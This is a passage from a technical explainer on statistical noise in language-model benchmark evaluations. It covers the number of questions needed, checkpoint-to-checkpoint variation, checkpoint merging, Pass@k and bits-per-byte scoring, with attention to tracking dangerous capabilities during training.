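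The table uses this rule for checkpoints that pass about 20% of questions, assuming one attempt per question and 80% power. The last column applies when each checkpoint gets its own set of questions, which doubles the variance.

| True change to detect | Questions needed, same set for both | Questions needed per checkpoint, fresh sets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 126 | 251 |
| 5 points | 502 | 1,005 |
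| 3 points | 1,395 | 2,791 |
| 2 points | 3,140 | 6,279 |
| 1 point | 12,558 | 25,116 |

With the running example's 100 questions, the minimum detectable change is 11 points. With 500 questions it is 5 points.

Wang also applies the rule to HumanEval, a set of 164 Python programming problems, and reports the difference needed for significance at the 5% level. The table below gives that difference, calculated from the rule, and the larger true change that the test would detect 80% of the time.

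| Pass rate on HumanEval | Standard error of the difference | Measured difference needed for significance | Minimum detectable change at 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3.9 points | 7.7 points | 10.9 points |
| 80% | 3.1 points | 6.1 points | 8.7 points |
| 90% | 2.3 points | 4.6 points | 6.6 points |

Card and colleagues gave an early warning about low power in language research when they studied GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests that researchers then used to compare models. For MRPC, a GLUE test with 1,725 questions, they estimated that a new model would have to beat the best existing one by 1.62 points for a comparison to have 80% power. Papers claiming a new record on MRPC reported an average improvement of only 0.63 points. Across all the improvements they collected, Card and colleagues estimated that only 46% of comparisons had adequate power.

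Significant results from tests with low statistical power also tend to overstate the true effect. Suppose a checkpoint's true pass rate rises from 20% to 25% and the developer tests it on 100 questions. The standard error is about 4 points, so only a measured rise of at least 7.8 points is significant. The developer will measure a rise that large about 24% of the time, and the average measured rise in those cases is about 10 points, twice the true rise.

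### Where the rule fails

Wang found that the noise is larger than the rule predicts on multiple-choice tests where models do little better than guess. If two checkpoints both guess among four options, each has a 25% chance of being correct on every question, and the variance of the difference is 2 × 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375. The rule gives half of that, so the developer would need twice as many questions as it suggests. Wang's data come entirely from tests of correctness, so the rule may not apply to other kinds of score.

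The rule can also underestimate the number of questions needed when a checkpoint has gained a new skill. Suppose the score rises from 20% to 30% only because the model now always passes one type of question that it used to always fail, and that type makes up a tenth of the test. Because the gain is concentrated in those questions, ω² is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. If the answer variances still add up to 0.16, the developer needs 196 questions instead of 126. Developers testing for dangerous capabilities should expect some gains of this kind, since learning to use one tool may let a model complete a whole group of tasks.

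When questions are related, more of them are needed to detect a change, as with a single score. Kotawala examined the top ten models on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. In 4 of the 9 comparisons between neighbouring ranks, the test was too small to detect a difference of the measured size with 80% power. After accounting for similarities between questions in the same subject, it was too small in 6 of the 9. The correction applies the formula for clustered standard errors to the difference in each question's score between checkpoints, rather than to the score itself.

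### More questions or more attempts?

More attempts per question reduce only the answer noise, so their value depends on its share of the total noise. Wang found that answer noise usually exceeds question noise in paired comparisons at temperatures between 0.7 and 1. If ω² were exactly zero, only the total number of attempts would matter, and a developer could detect a rise from 20% to 25% with either one attempt at each of 502 questions or four attempts at each of 126.

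In practice ω² is above zero, and extra attempts stop helping much once (σ_A² + σ_B²)/K is well below ω². In Miller's example with 198 questions, ten attempts per question lower the minimum detectable change to about 7.5 points. Unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6 points, so detecting a smaller change requires more questions.

Training runs in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) illustrate how much averaging can help. The team used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter coding model to insert bugs into real software and then repair them. They compared it with the same starting model trained on bug descriptions and tests that people had written or selected. Training lasted 150 steps, and during each run the team tested the model on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with one attempt per task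 at temperature 1.0.

Wei and colleagues report a typical paired standard error of about 2 points. The model that trained on its own bugs gained 10.4 points over the run, about five standard errors, so it almost certainly improved. But the minimum detectable change between two individual checkpoints was about 5.6 points, so the evaluation could not reliably detect many of the smaller differences along the way.

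Wang used these training curves to show the effect of averaging. Comparing single checkpoints gave a z-score of 1.7, which is not significant. Averaging over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. Neighbouring checkpoints are similar models, so one attempt from each of the five works much like five attempts from one of them.

Averaging worked so well because there was little question noise. The standard error from question noise was about a sixth of that from answer noise, so its variance was about 1/36 as large. If the answer variance is 1, averaging five checkpoints reduces the total variance from 1 + 1/36 to 1/5 + 1/36. The standard error falls by a factor of 2.1, which would raise a z-score of 1.7 to 3.6, close to what Wang found. If question noise had been as large as answer noise, the z-score would have risen only to 2.2.

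This averaging requires no further testing if the developer has already scored all the checkpoints. The result describes a stretch of training rather than one checkpoint, and averaging also reduces checkpoint noise. Wang adds that when answer noise dominates, developers can reasonably estimate the noise in a comparison from the fluctuations in a training curve, because the question noise that those fluctuations leave out is small.

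Bjarnason and colleagues calculated how many complete runs of SWE-bench Verified each agent needs. The median standard deviation between runs in their experiments was 1.5 points. At that level, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% power takes about 9 runs per agent, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36. These figures leave out question noise, which Wang estimates at 0.22 points for a paired difference on this test. Including it raises the requirement to 10 runs for a 2-point difference and about 57 for a 1-point difference.

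To estimate ω² from earlier results, a developer should subtract the answer noise that remains after averaging each question's attempts. With five attempts per question, a fifth of the answer variance remains and gets counted as question noise. When Wang tested this with five answers per MATH500 question, uncorrected estimates were typically off by about 70%, even with 2,000 resampled questions.

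Many attempts can also make a trivial difference statistically significant. In an example from Wang, model A has a 60% chance of answering each question correctly and model B has a 61% chance. With enough attempts, a developer can be sure that B is better, but must still decide whether one percentage point matters.

The average pass rate may also be the wrong measure of what a patient attacker could do. Wang imagines one model that solves every problem 10% of the time and another that always solves half the problems and never solves the rest. The second model's average is 50%, compared with 10% for the first, but the first can solve every problem given enough attempts and a reliable way to check answers.

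### Why lowering the temperature doesn't help

Lowering the temperature can reduce answer noise without extra attempts, but it can also turn that noise into question noise, which extra attempts can't remove. Miller gives an example with true-or-false questions on which a model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100%. At temperature 1, the question variance is 1/12 and the answer variance is 1/6, for a total of 1/4. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every chance above 50% becomes 100% and every chance below 50% becomes 0%. The answer variance disappears, but the question variance rises to 1/4.

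With one attempt per question, the total variance is the same at both temperatures. With more attempts, it falls towards 1/12 at temperature 1 but stays at 1/4 at temperature 0. Wang observed a similar pattern on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. Answer noise was larger at temperature 0.8 and question noise was larger at 0.2, but their total was about the same.

For agents, lowering the temperature may not reduce answer noise. Bjarnason and colleagues tested six combinations of model and software tools at temperature 0 and at a recommended higher setting. The standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature 0, and for one combination it rose from 0.7 to 1.2 points. Lowering the temperature can also shift the score, so a developer should choose the temperature that best represents how people will use the model and reduce noise in other ways.

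### Measuring a change and measuring a level

Reusing the same questions removes much of the question noise from a measured change, but none of it from a comparison between one checkpoint's score and a fixed capability threshold. For a threshold, the number of questions needed is

**n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² (question variance + answer variance/K)/δ²**

where δ is the distance between the true pass rate and the threshold.

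Wang measured both kinds of error on SWE-bench Verified, using 150 models. Question noise contributed 1.8 points to the standard error of a single score but only 0.22 points to that of a paired difference. With one attempt per task, the total standard errors were 2.2 points for a score and 1.9 points for a difference. The table shows what can be detected with 500 tasks at 80% power, based on these figures.

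| Attempts per task | Smallest detectable distance from a threshold | Smallest detectable change between checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.2 points | 5.3 points |
| 5 | 5.3 points | 2.4 points |
| 20 | 5.1 points | 1.3 points |
| Unlimited | 5.0 points | 0.6 points |

With one attempt per task, a change between two checkpoints and a score's distance from a threshold are almost equally hard to measure, because the change contains answer noise from both checkpoints. With more attempts, the change becomes easier to measure than the distance. With five attempts per task, 500 tasks are enough to detect a change of 2.4 points, but detecting the same distance from a threshold would take about 2,300 tasks. The true errors are probably somewhat larger, because Wang did not correct for tasks that come from the same software project. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder test with 731 tasks, question noise is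 also smaller in a difference (0.25 points) than in a score (1.3 points).

Adding up precisely measured changes doesn't avoid this problem. Suppose an early checkpoint scores 20% and later comparisons show a gain of 6 points. The resulting estimate of 26% still contains the question noise from the original 20%. If the test was 3 points too easy for the early checkpoint, the estimate will be about 3 points too high, however many attempts the developer makes.

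## How much do scores move between neighbouring checkpoints?

The comparisons so far treat each checkpoint as a finished model with a fixed pass rate. To tell whether training has made lasting progress, a developer also has to allow for checkpoint noise, whose standard deviation is τ.

### Why the pass rate moves

Because each training step responds to one batch of data, the parameters fluctuate around their overall trend. *Hidden Sensitivity in LLM Pre-training* (2026) tested how arbitrary their path can be by copying a small model at several points in training, changing each copy's parameters by a tiny amount, and continuing training. For the copy made at step 2,000, the parameter changes over the next 200 steps were almost independent of those in the original run. For the copy made at step 4,000, the two sets of changes agreed to within 4%.

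On some questions, a model is so close to switching between a right and a wrong answer that a small change in its parameters flips the result. Nishida, Isonuma and Oda (*Instability in Downstream Task Performance During LLM Pretraining*, 2025) followed individual questions through the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter model and found many that kept switching between right and wrong well beyond early training. If the questions flip independently, the flips mostly cancel out in the total score on a long test.

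Other changes move many answers at once. *Olmo 3* (2025) dropped BoolQ, a test of yes-or-no questions, because its models usually oscillated between the more common answer and the less common one. If the correct answer is yes for 60% of questions, a model that switches from always answering yes to always answering no falls from 60% to 40%. Using ten times as many questions would make both scores more precise, but the 20-point swing would remain. Similarly, an agent that becomes slightly more likely to give up early could fail many long tasks at once.

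A longer test can't remove checkpoint noise. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) examined the effect of test length by drawing random subsets of questions from six tests. Adding questions improved every test up to about 1,000 questions, but some improved little after that. The longest test, with about 33,000 questions written by a language model, had the highest checkpoint noise of the six. It was noisier than a sample of just 300 questions from ARC-Easy, a school science test.

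### Measurements during pretraining

Heineman and colleagues define noise as a relative standard deviation:

**noise = (standard deviation of the final checkpoints' scores) ÷ (mean of those scores)**

On ARC-Challenge, a harder set of science questions, the scores of the final 30 checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model spanned 1.7 points. Thirty values from a bell curve typically span about four standard deviations, so the standard deviation was probably around 0.4 points. Some of that may not be τ. The test has nearly 1,200 questions, and if 8% of them each had an independent 50% chance of being answered correctly at each checkpoint, that alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.4 points. The standard deviation also counts steady improvement as noise, because it measures scatter around the mean and not around a trend.

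Measuring noise between checkpoints requires only one training run. To see whether it captures other kinds of randomness, Heineman and colleagues trained several models that differed only in their random starting parameters and others that differed only in the order of the training data. Tests with high checkpoint noise also tended to have high noise between runs. The R² was 0.82 for starting parameters and 0.86 for data order, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. So if a test's scores jump around near the end of a run, the final score would probably have differed with another random start.

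The table gives their noise figures for four larger models over the final 30 checkpoints, which were saved 1,000 steps apart. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and MMLU contains multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects.

| Test | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion | 13 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 1.0% | 2.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| ARC-Challenge | 2.1% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
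| GSM8K | 15.3% | 5.3% | 3.7% | 2.4% |
| HumanEval | 12.4% | 6.3% | 6.1% | 3.7% |
| MATH500 | 53.9% | 16.8% | 14.6% | 8.9% |

These are percentages of the score, not percentage points. Noise of 3.7% on a HumanEval score of 50% would be 1.9 points, or about three of the 164 problems. The figures for maths and code fall steeply with model size, partly because larger models score higher, so the same scatter is a smaller percentage of the mean. Nishida and colleagues measured the average change between consecutive checkpoints without dividing by the score, and found no consistent decrease with model size across seven models with 150 million to 13 billion parameters.

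The amount of movement also depends on the task. Over the last fifth of the checkpoints of their 13-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation was 2.9 points on multiple-choice questions, 1.8 points on judging whether one sentence follows from another, and 0.5 points on maths problems. The standard deviation of the overall score was only 0.6 points, about what we would expect if scores on each type of task moved independently. So a checkpoint that scores unusually well on one type of task is not generally a better model overall, and a broad average can look steady while scores on the dangerous skill a developer is tracking move a good deal.

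*Tucano 2 Cool* (2026), a report on Portuguese language models, gives the average absolute change in score between successive checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter model. It ranges from 2.1 points on a bar exam to 12.7 points on a test of whether one sentence implies another. If checkpoint scores vary independently and follow a normal distribution, their standard deviation is 0.89 times the average change, or 1.9 and 11.3 points here. The changes include any real progress between checkpoints, but progress alone is unlikely to explain an average change of nearly 13 points.

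An earlier study, *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (Madaan, Singh and colleagues, 2024), measured noise between runs. The team trained ten 7-billion-parameter models differing only in their random starting parameters, saved 21 checkpoints of each, and calculated how much the ten scores varied at each checkpoint. The last column of the table gives the standard error of a single score, which is the published 95% margin divided by 1.96.

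| Test | Questions | Standard deviation between runs | Standard error of one score |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | 100 | 2.2 points | 4.2 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 1.1 points | 2.0 points |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,165 | 0.8 points | 1.4 points |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 6,511 | 0.9 points | 0.5 points |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.2 points | 0.5 points |
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |

Madaan and colleagues conclude that variation between runs is generally well below the 95% margin. But on two of the three largest tests, it exceeds the standard error, and adding questions would do little to help. On the small tests, the limited number of questions is the larger problem. The variation on MMLU may reflect guessing patterns more than knowledge, because these models scored close to the 25% that guessing would give.

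### Measurements from later training

Published measurements for reinforcement learning are scarcer. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fitted a curve to the pass rate in each of three independent runs of one training recipe, and found that the level where the curve flattens varied by about ±2 points. Each curve draws on many checkpoints, so scores at individual checkpoints probably vary more.

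*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports an experiment that repeated one fine-tuning recipe with different random seeds and tested each resulting model on the same 1,000 questions. The variation between training runs was about twice the test's usual sampling margin of ±3.4 points.

Some movement that looks like checkpoint noise is answer noise. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) reports that repeated evaluations of the same reinforcement-learning checkpoint had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 1.3 points for models with 14 and 32 billion parameters, and 4.2 to 5.6 points for a 4-billion-parameter model. If single evaluations of two neighbouring checkpoints of the 4-billion-parameter model differed by 5 points, the difference would give no reason to think that the model had changed.

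Changes between neighbouring checkpoints are hard to judge on a small test. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes two reinforcement-learning runs in which the developers scored many checkpoints on a 19-question test and released the top-scoring checkpoint from each. All scores were at least 14 out of 19. At a pass rate near 90%, the default split predicts answer noise of about one question, so a gap of one or two questions between neighbours is weak evidence of a real change. Both runs also contained a stretch of consecutive checkpoints with 18 or more passes, which is better evidence of a real improvement because answer noise doesn't persist from one checkpoint to the next.

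Choosing the highest score also overstates the true pass rate on average. Suppose ten checkpoints all have a true pass rate of 40% on the same 36 questions, with one attempt per question. Answer noise alone then makes the best score exceed 40% by about 9 points on average. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a 36-question evaluation whose ranking changed when it grew to 500 questions.

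Real gains can be short-lived too. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained models on school maths problems with rewards assigned at random. Of 96 runs that started from one stage of pretraining, 35 reached 50% at some scheduled evaluation, but only 15 finished with at least 50%. Even those 15 scored below 50% when answers had to be in the correct format. The training is unusual, but it shows that a developer can be misled by treating a run's peak score as the level it has reached.

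### How to estimate τ

A developer can estimate τ from checkpoints that are already saved:

1. Score a series of neighbouring checkpoints on the same questions, with the same settings, so that question noise adds little to the scatter.
2. Fit a straight line through the scores and calculate the standard deviation s of the scores around it. The line removes steady improvement.
3. Estimate the answer variance. For a question with K attempts and an observed pass rate p, this is p(1 − p) × K/(K − 1), averaged over all questions. With only one attempt per question, the developer has to use a default such as p(1 − p)/2.
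4. Subtract the expected answer noise from the observed scatter:

**τ² = s² − (answer variance)/(nK)**

Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 2.5 points around the trend, on a test of 500 questions with one attempt each and an answer variance of 0.10. The expected answer noise is √(0.10/500), or 1.4 points. Subtracting its square from the square of the standard deviation gives τ² = 6.25 − 2.0 = 4.25, so τ is about 2.1 points. If the difference is negative, answer noise is enough to explain the scatter, and the best estimate of τ is zero.

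Re-evaluating one saved checkpoint several times is another way to measure answer noise, and it makes no assumption about how pass rates vary between questions. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), a study of small game-playing agents, evaluation noise accounted for 16% of the variance between training runs for one type of agent and 37% for another. When the experimenters replayed 30 runs' saved checkpoints with new random seeds, their verdict on whether the agent had learned the task changed for 8 of the runs.

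An estimate of τ from a few checkpoints is very rough. In the example, if the movements are independent and normally distributed, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.9 to 4.6 points with 10 checkpoints and from 1.4 to 3.1 points with 30. An estimate from 20 checkpoints would be within 20% of the true value only about four times in five. Heineman and colleagues found that, for most tests, the standard deviation over 20 checkpoints was almost always within 20% of the value over 30, but they drew the 20 from the same 30, so the two figures had to be similar.

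The subtraction also fails to remove flips that are specific to single questions. These matter most when the model always gives its most likely answer, because the answer variance is then zero and the formula counts every flip as part of τ. The developer can avoid this by splitting the test into two random halves, fitting a separate trend to each half's scores, and calculating the covariance between the two sets of deviations. This covariance estimates τ² because real movement in the pass rate shifts both halves together, while independent flips and answer noise affect only one half at a time.

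Once τ is known, it sets a limit on what two checkpoints can reveal about lasting progress. Each contributes τ² to the variance of the difference, so even with unlimited questions and attempts, the minimum detectable change is

**δ = 2.80 × √2 × τ ≈ 4τ**

at the usual settings. With a τ of 2.1 points, two checkpoints can't reliably reveal a lasting rise of less than about 8 points. With a τ of 0.5 points, the limit is 2 points.

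### Averaging scores over checkpoints

The simplest remedy is to average the scores of several neighbouring checkpoints, as Wang did with the coding model's training curve. Averaging reduces τ² in the same proportion as the answer variance if the checkpoints' movements are independent, but by less if the checkpoints are so close together that they share a temporary rise or fall. The average also lags behind sudden changes.

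Averaging scores over several checkpoints can prevent wrong conclusions about which training method works better. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) compares 12 pairs of training runs. On BLiMP, a test of grammar, the typical difference between methods was smaller than the variation between checkpoints of one run. In five or six of the 12 pairs, the method that led at a single checkpoint was no longer ahead when scores were averaged over several. The average score on other language tasks varied less between checkpoints, and none of the pairs reversed on that measure.

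Heineman and colleagues tested the benefit of averaging by measuring how often small models' scores correctly predict which of two training datasets will produce the better large model. Averaging the scores of the final checkpoints, for both the small and the large models, raised the share of correct predictions from 68.9% to 71.3% on a combined score from 30 tests. On individual tests, most changes were smaller and some were slightly negative. In forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's results from those of smaller models, averaging reduced the error from 7.5% to 3.9% on GSM8K, but only from 1.03% to 0.86% on the combined score. The gains may be modest partly because these experiments used a scoring method that already had little noise.

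### Merging checkpoints

Instead of averaging scores, a developer can average the parameters themselves. *MaP*, the study by Wang and colleagues, takes each parameter's mean over the last N checkpoints and tests the resulting model. Training continues from the latest ordinary checkpoint, so merging doesn't affect the run. If the random part of each checkpoint's parameters has variance Σ and the average correlation between checkpoints is ρ, the merged model's variance is

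**(Σ/N) × [1 + (N − 1)ρ]**

Averaging over five checkpoints reduces the variance by 80% if they are uncorrelated, but by only 40% if their correlation is 0.5. Wang and colleagues argue that their checkpoints are far enough apart to be nearly uncorrelated, but they base this on theory, not on a measured correlation.

This formula describes the parameters and may not apply to the score. Nishida and colleagues link the two by assuming that the score changes in proportion to small changes in the parameters, which implies that a merged model scores about the same as the average of its checkpoints. *MaP* reports that merged models score higher than this average, and sometimes higher than the best checkpoint in the group, so the assumption can't be quite right. The score is better pictured as height on a hill, with each checkpoint a random distance from the top. The average of their positions is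 closer to the top than most of them are, so merging raises the score as well as steadying it. Nishida and colleagues saw both effects in their experiments, where one merging window raised the overall score from 47.7 to 48.3 and reduced its standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.4 points.

Merging requires only one evaluation but does not reduce answer noise, so *MaP* combines it with Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. To test the combination, Wang and colleagues calculated the rank correlation between a checkpoint's score and its position in training. This equals 1 if every checkpoint scores higher than all earlier ones, and is close to 0 if the order is random.

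For a model with 8 billion parameters, merging five checkpoints and scoring with Pass@16 raised the average rank correlation on four maths and coding tests from 0.652 to 0.808. This means the share of checkpoint pairs in the expected order rose from about 83% to 90%. The combination raised the correlation on all four tests, but merging alone lowered it on HumanEval from 0.378 to 0.310. For a 4-billion-parameter model, the combination lowered the correlation on a maths test from 0.663 to 0.617. Merging more checkpoints doesn't always help. In one experiment, merging 12 gave a lower correlation than merging 8 on ten of 14 tests.

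The correlations are uncertain because each comes from a single training run. For a 1-billion-parameter model on HumanEval, the 95% interval was −0.31 to 0.57 with the original method and 0.00 to 0.89 with the full method. The average improvement is probably real because it is large and appears in all three models, but results for individual tests are weak evidence.

### Does Pass@k reduce noise?

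Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical argument for Pass@k. If a model passes one attempt at a question with probability p, then

**Pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

and an estimate from K attempts has a variance of roughly k²(1 − p)^(2(k − 1)) × p(1 − p)/K. They compare this with p(1 − p), the variance of a single attempt, and conclude that Pass@k is much less noisy.

That comparison changes two things at once, because it compares many attempts with one. It also leaves out the signal. A small rise in p raises Pass@k by k(1 − p)^(k − 1) times that amount, and the standard deviation of the estimate is multiplied by the same factor. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore the same for every k, as long as this approximation holds, and only increasing K improves it.

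Suppose a checkpoint's chance of passing one question rises from 1% to 2%. The table shows how visible the rise is under each scoring method, using exact standard deviations at the original 1%.

| Score for one question | Rise in expected score | Standard deviation | Rise ÷ standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 1.0 point | 9.9 points | 0.10 |
| Average of 16 attempts | 1.0 point | 2.5 points | 0.40 |
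| Pass@16 from the same 16 attempts | 12.8 points | 35.6 points | 0.36 |

Using 16 attempts makes the rise four times as large relative to the noise, and switching to Pass@16 loses a little of that gain. Pass@16 is noisier than a single attempt unless p, the chance of solving a question in one attempt, is above about 12%, so the claim that it has lower variance is false for questions that a model has barely begun to solve.

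Over a whole test, Pass@k can still help because it changes how much each question counts. With k = 16, a small improvement on a question with a 1% pass rate counts about 14 times as much as it would in an ordinary average, while the same improvement on a question with a 50% pass rate counts for almost nothing. If most of the progress during training is on hard questions, Pass@16 will track it better than the average does.

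The data in *MaP* are consistent with this. Pass@16 gave a higher rank correlation than the average pass rate on all four generative tests, with the largest gain on GSM8K, from 0.498 to 0.719. Both scores used the same 16 attempts per question, so extra attempts can't explain the gains. On multiple-choice tests, Pass@k lowered the correlation. On CMMLU, a Chinese test of academic knowledge, it fell from 0.910 with the usual scoring to 0.304 with Pass@4. A model that guesses at random among four options has a 68% chance of being right at least once in four attempts.

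### A merged model is a different model

Wang and colleagues say that testing during pretraining is meant to measure the model's underlying capability, and that a single checkpoint gives only a noisy snapshot of it. They think a merged model approximates what the run would produce if the developer gradually lowered the learning rate to let the parameters settle. That makes merging a sensible way to follow a trend or compare two training methods.

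Merging checkpoints is less suitable for finding out what a particular checkpoint can do. The evaluators create the merged model, and it may score higher or lower than the checkpoint stored on the developer's servers. If the latest checkpoint is unusually good at a dangerous task, merging it with four weaker ones may hide this, and a thief who copied the latest checkpoint would still have the better model. A developer who has promised to act when a checkpoint reaches a capability threshold therefore needs to test that checkpoint directly, with enough attempts to control the answer noise.

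The merged model is also worth testing if it might be stronger than any of the checkpoints it combines. Anyone who obtains several checkpoints can average their parameters without further training, so a security assessment that tests only the original checkpoints could underestimate what a thief would gain.

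## Which scoring methods and question choices give more precision for the same compute?

Adding questions, attempts or checkpoints takes more computing time. A developer can also get more information from each question by scoring answers more finely or by asking only the most informative questions.

### The probability of the correct answer

A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token before it picks one. If a multiple-choice question needs only a letter as its answer, the software can use the probability of the correct letter as the score instead of sampling an answer. If that probability is 0.3, the score is 0.3, whereas a sampled answer would score 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. The expected score is the same, but using the probability removes the noise from sampling answers.

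Miller calculates the saving for a test on which the chance of a correct answer, x, is spread evenly between 0 and 1:

1. The question variance is the mean of x² minus the square of the mean of x, or 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12.
2. A sampled answer has variance x(1 − x), which averages 1/2 − 1/3 = 1/6.
3. With one sampled answer per question, the total variance is 1/12 + 1/6 = 1/4.
4. Reading the probability removes the 1/6 and leaves 1/12, a reduction of two-thirds.

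Reducing the variance by two-thirds improves precision as much as tripling the number of questions. The two-thirds figure depends on x being evenly spread. For the checkpoint that passes 20% of questions, half of the variance is answer noise under the default split, so the reduction would be one half.

The saving can be much larger in a paired comparison, where answer noise usually accounts for most of the variance. Suppose ω² is 0.01, the two answer variances add up to 0.16, and checkpoint noise is negligible. Detecting a 5-point change then takes 534 questions with one sampled answer each, but only about 31 with probabilities.

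Scoring by token probability works only when the model answers immediately. If the model reasons first, its chance of success depends on every line of reasoning it might write, and no single token's probability measures that. The method therefore suits knowledge tests on pretraining checkpoints, but not agentic tasks.

### Bits per byte

For longer answers, the software can feed the model the correct answer and measure how probable the model finds it:

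**bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the correct answer) ÷ (length of the answer in bytes)**

Lower bits-per-byte scores are better, and each English letter takes one byte. If a model gives a five-letter answer a probability of 1/32, the score is 5 bits / 5 bytes = 1.0. If the probability doubles to 1/16, the score falls to 0.8. A rise from one in a million to two in a million would also lower the score by 0.2, so bits per byte can track progress long before a model starts passing.

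Heineman and colleagues compared bits per byte with each test's usual score. They calculated a signal-to-noise ratio by dividing the spread of scores among 25 small models, each trained on different data, by the noise between checkpoints. They also checked how often two training datasets ranked in the same order with 150-million-parameter models as with 1-billion-parameter models. Guessing would be right half the time. In the table, Minerva MATH is a set of maths problems and MBPP is a set of short Python problems.

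| Test | Signal-to-noise, usual score | Signal-to-noise, bits per byte | Correct rankings, usual score | Correct rankings, bits per byte |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 9.8 | 35.9 | 89.0% | 92.0% |
| ARC-Challenge | 6.6 | 44.8 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| GSM8K | 1.2 | 7.0 | 46.0% | 76.7% |
| Minerva MATH | 1.9 | 88.6 | 51.0% | 90.0% |
| HumanEval | 6.1 | 25.1 | 74.3% | 95.7% |
| MBPP | 2.0 | 41.8 | 68.3% | 95.3% |
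| Average of 30 tests | 10.0 | 31.5 | 77.0% | 83.7% |

The gains are largest on maths and code, which models this small can barely do. On GSM8K and Minerva MATH, the usual score ranked datasets no better than chance.

On 73% of tests, bits per byte also reduced the error in forecasts of a 13-billion-parameter model's results. The error fell from 11.9% to 1.9% on Minerva MATH but rose from 7.6% to 27.8% on SQuAD, a reading test. The study uses the same score to rank the small models and to define the correct ranking of the large ones, so the table mostly shows that small models' bits per byte predict large models' bits per byte. It is weaker evidence that they predict which model will solve more problems.

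### Partial credit

Agentic tasks often have stages, and the simplest partial-credit score is the share of stages completed. These tasks rarely have one correct text whose probability the software could measure instead.

Suppose each task has four stages, and training raises the chance of passing each stage, once the agent reaches it, from 30% to 40%. The chance of finishing a task then rises from 0.8% to 2.6%, and the average share of stages completed rises from 10.6% to 16.2%. With one attempt per task, fresh tasks for each checkpoint and the usual 80% power, detecting the improvement takes about 845 tasks per checkpoint with pass-or-fail scoring and about 240 with partial credit.

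If the agent started at every stage in turn, as in the milestone method of Phuong and colleagues, the evaluation would need only about 88 tasks. This wouldn't save much computing time, because each task would involve four stage attempts instead of about one and a half. But good tasks are slow to write, so needing a third as many would still save a lot of work.

Partial credit can also mislead. If an agent gets better at the first three stages but can never pass the fourth, its score may climb to 75% while its chance of finishing stays at zero. Reporting each stage separately avoids this.

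### Dropping noisy questions

Heineman and colleagues also tried removing the noisiest parts of a test. They ranked the subjects in MMLU by signal-to-noise ratio and added them to a new test one at a time, starting with the highest. A version with 16 of the 57 subjects had a higher signal-to-noise ratio than the full test and ranked datasets correctly 2.6 percentage points more often. On a test written by a language model, six subjects were enough for a gain of 5 percentage points.

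They suggest that a low ratio may be a sign of poor-quality questions. Earlier research found 20 MMLU subjects in which at least 5% of the questions had errors, and ten of these were among the 20 subjects with the lowest ratios. This is weak evidence, since we would expect about seven by chance, and ten or more would occur by chance about 8% of the time.

While training a small Hindi model, Fatimah, Corrêa and colleagues (2026), in *Raising Bars, Not Parameters*, scored checkpoints about 10 billion tokens apart on ten tests and entirely dropped four whose scores were erratic or barely followed the course of training. Scores on one of the four, a test of opinions in film reviews, tended to get worse as training went on. They add that small models often struggle with questions that list lettered options, and that tests without listed options usually show progress earlier.

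Filtering is riskier in evaluations of dangerous capabilities. It would discard a group of tasks that every current model fails, because those tasks have no signal. But they may be the tasks that matter most a few months later.

### Can the choice of score create a sudden jump?

Some abilities seem to appear suddenly as models grow. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) mentions two explanations. Schaeffer and colleagues (2023) argued that such jumps can be artefacts of scores with thresholds. Du and colleagues (2024) linked them to real breaks at particular levels of pretraining loss.

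A scoring threshold can turn a steady rise in per-token accuracy into a pass rate that stays low and then climbs quickly. Suppose an answer has ten tokens and the checker accepts it only if all ten are right. If each token is right 70% of the time, independently, the model passes 3% of questions. At 80% it passes 11%, at 90% it passes 35%, and at 95% it passes 60%.

The jump may still matter in practice, because a ten-line program with one wrong line usually doesn't run, so an attacker benefits only when the whole program works. The smoother score makes the change easier to predict, but the useful ability still appears quickly. Some gains also stay abrupt under finer measurement. When Hu and colleagues measured tiny success rates, performance on some tasks still improved faster than their formula allowed.

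Krajewski and colleagues show that a pass rate can be fairly predictable even when it looks sudden. They ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and fitted this law to each of 12 tests:

**−log Q = A/C^α**

Q is the pass rate, rescaled on multiple-choice tests so that guessing counts as zero. C is the computing power used in training, and A and α are constants for each test. Suppose ten times as much compute halves −log Q, and so replaces Q with its square root. Starting from 0.01%, the pass rate would rise to 1%, 10%, 32% and 56% with successive tenfold increases in compute. A 500-question test would probably show no passes at 0.01% and about 5, 50, 158 and 281 at the higher rates, even though Q rises smoothly with compute under this law.

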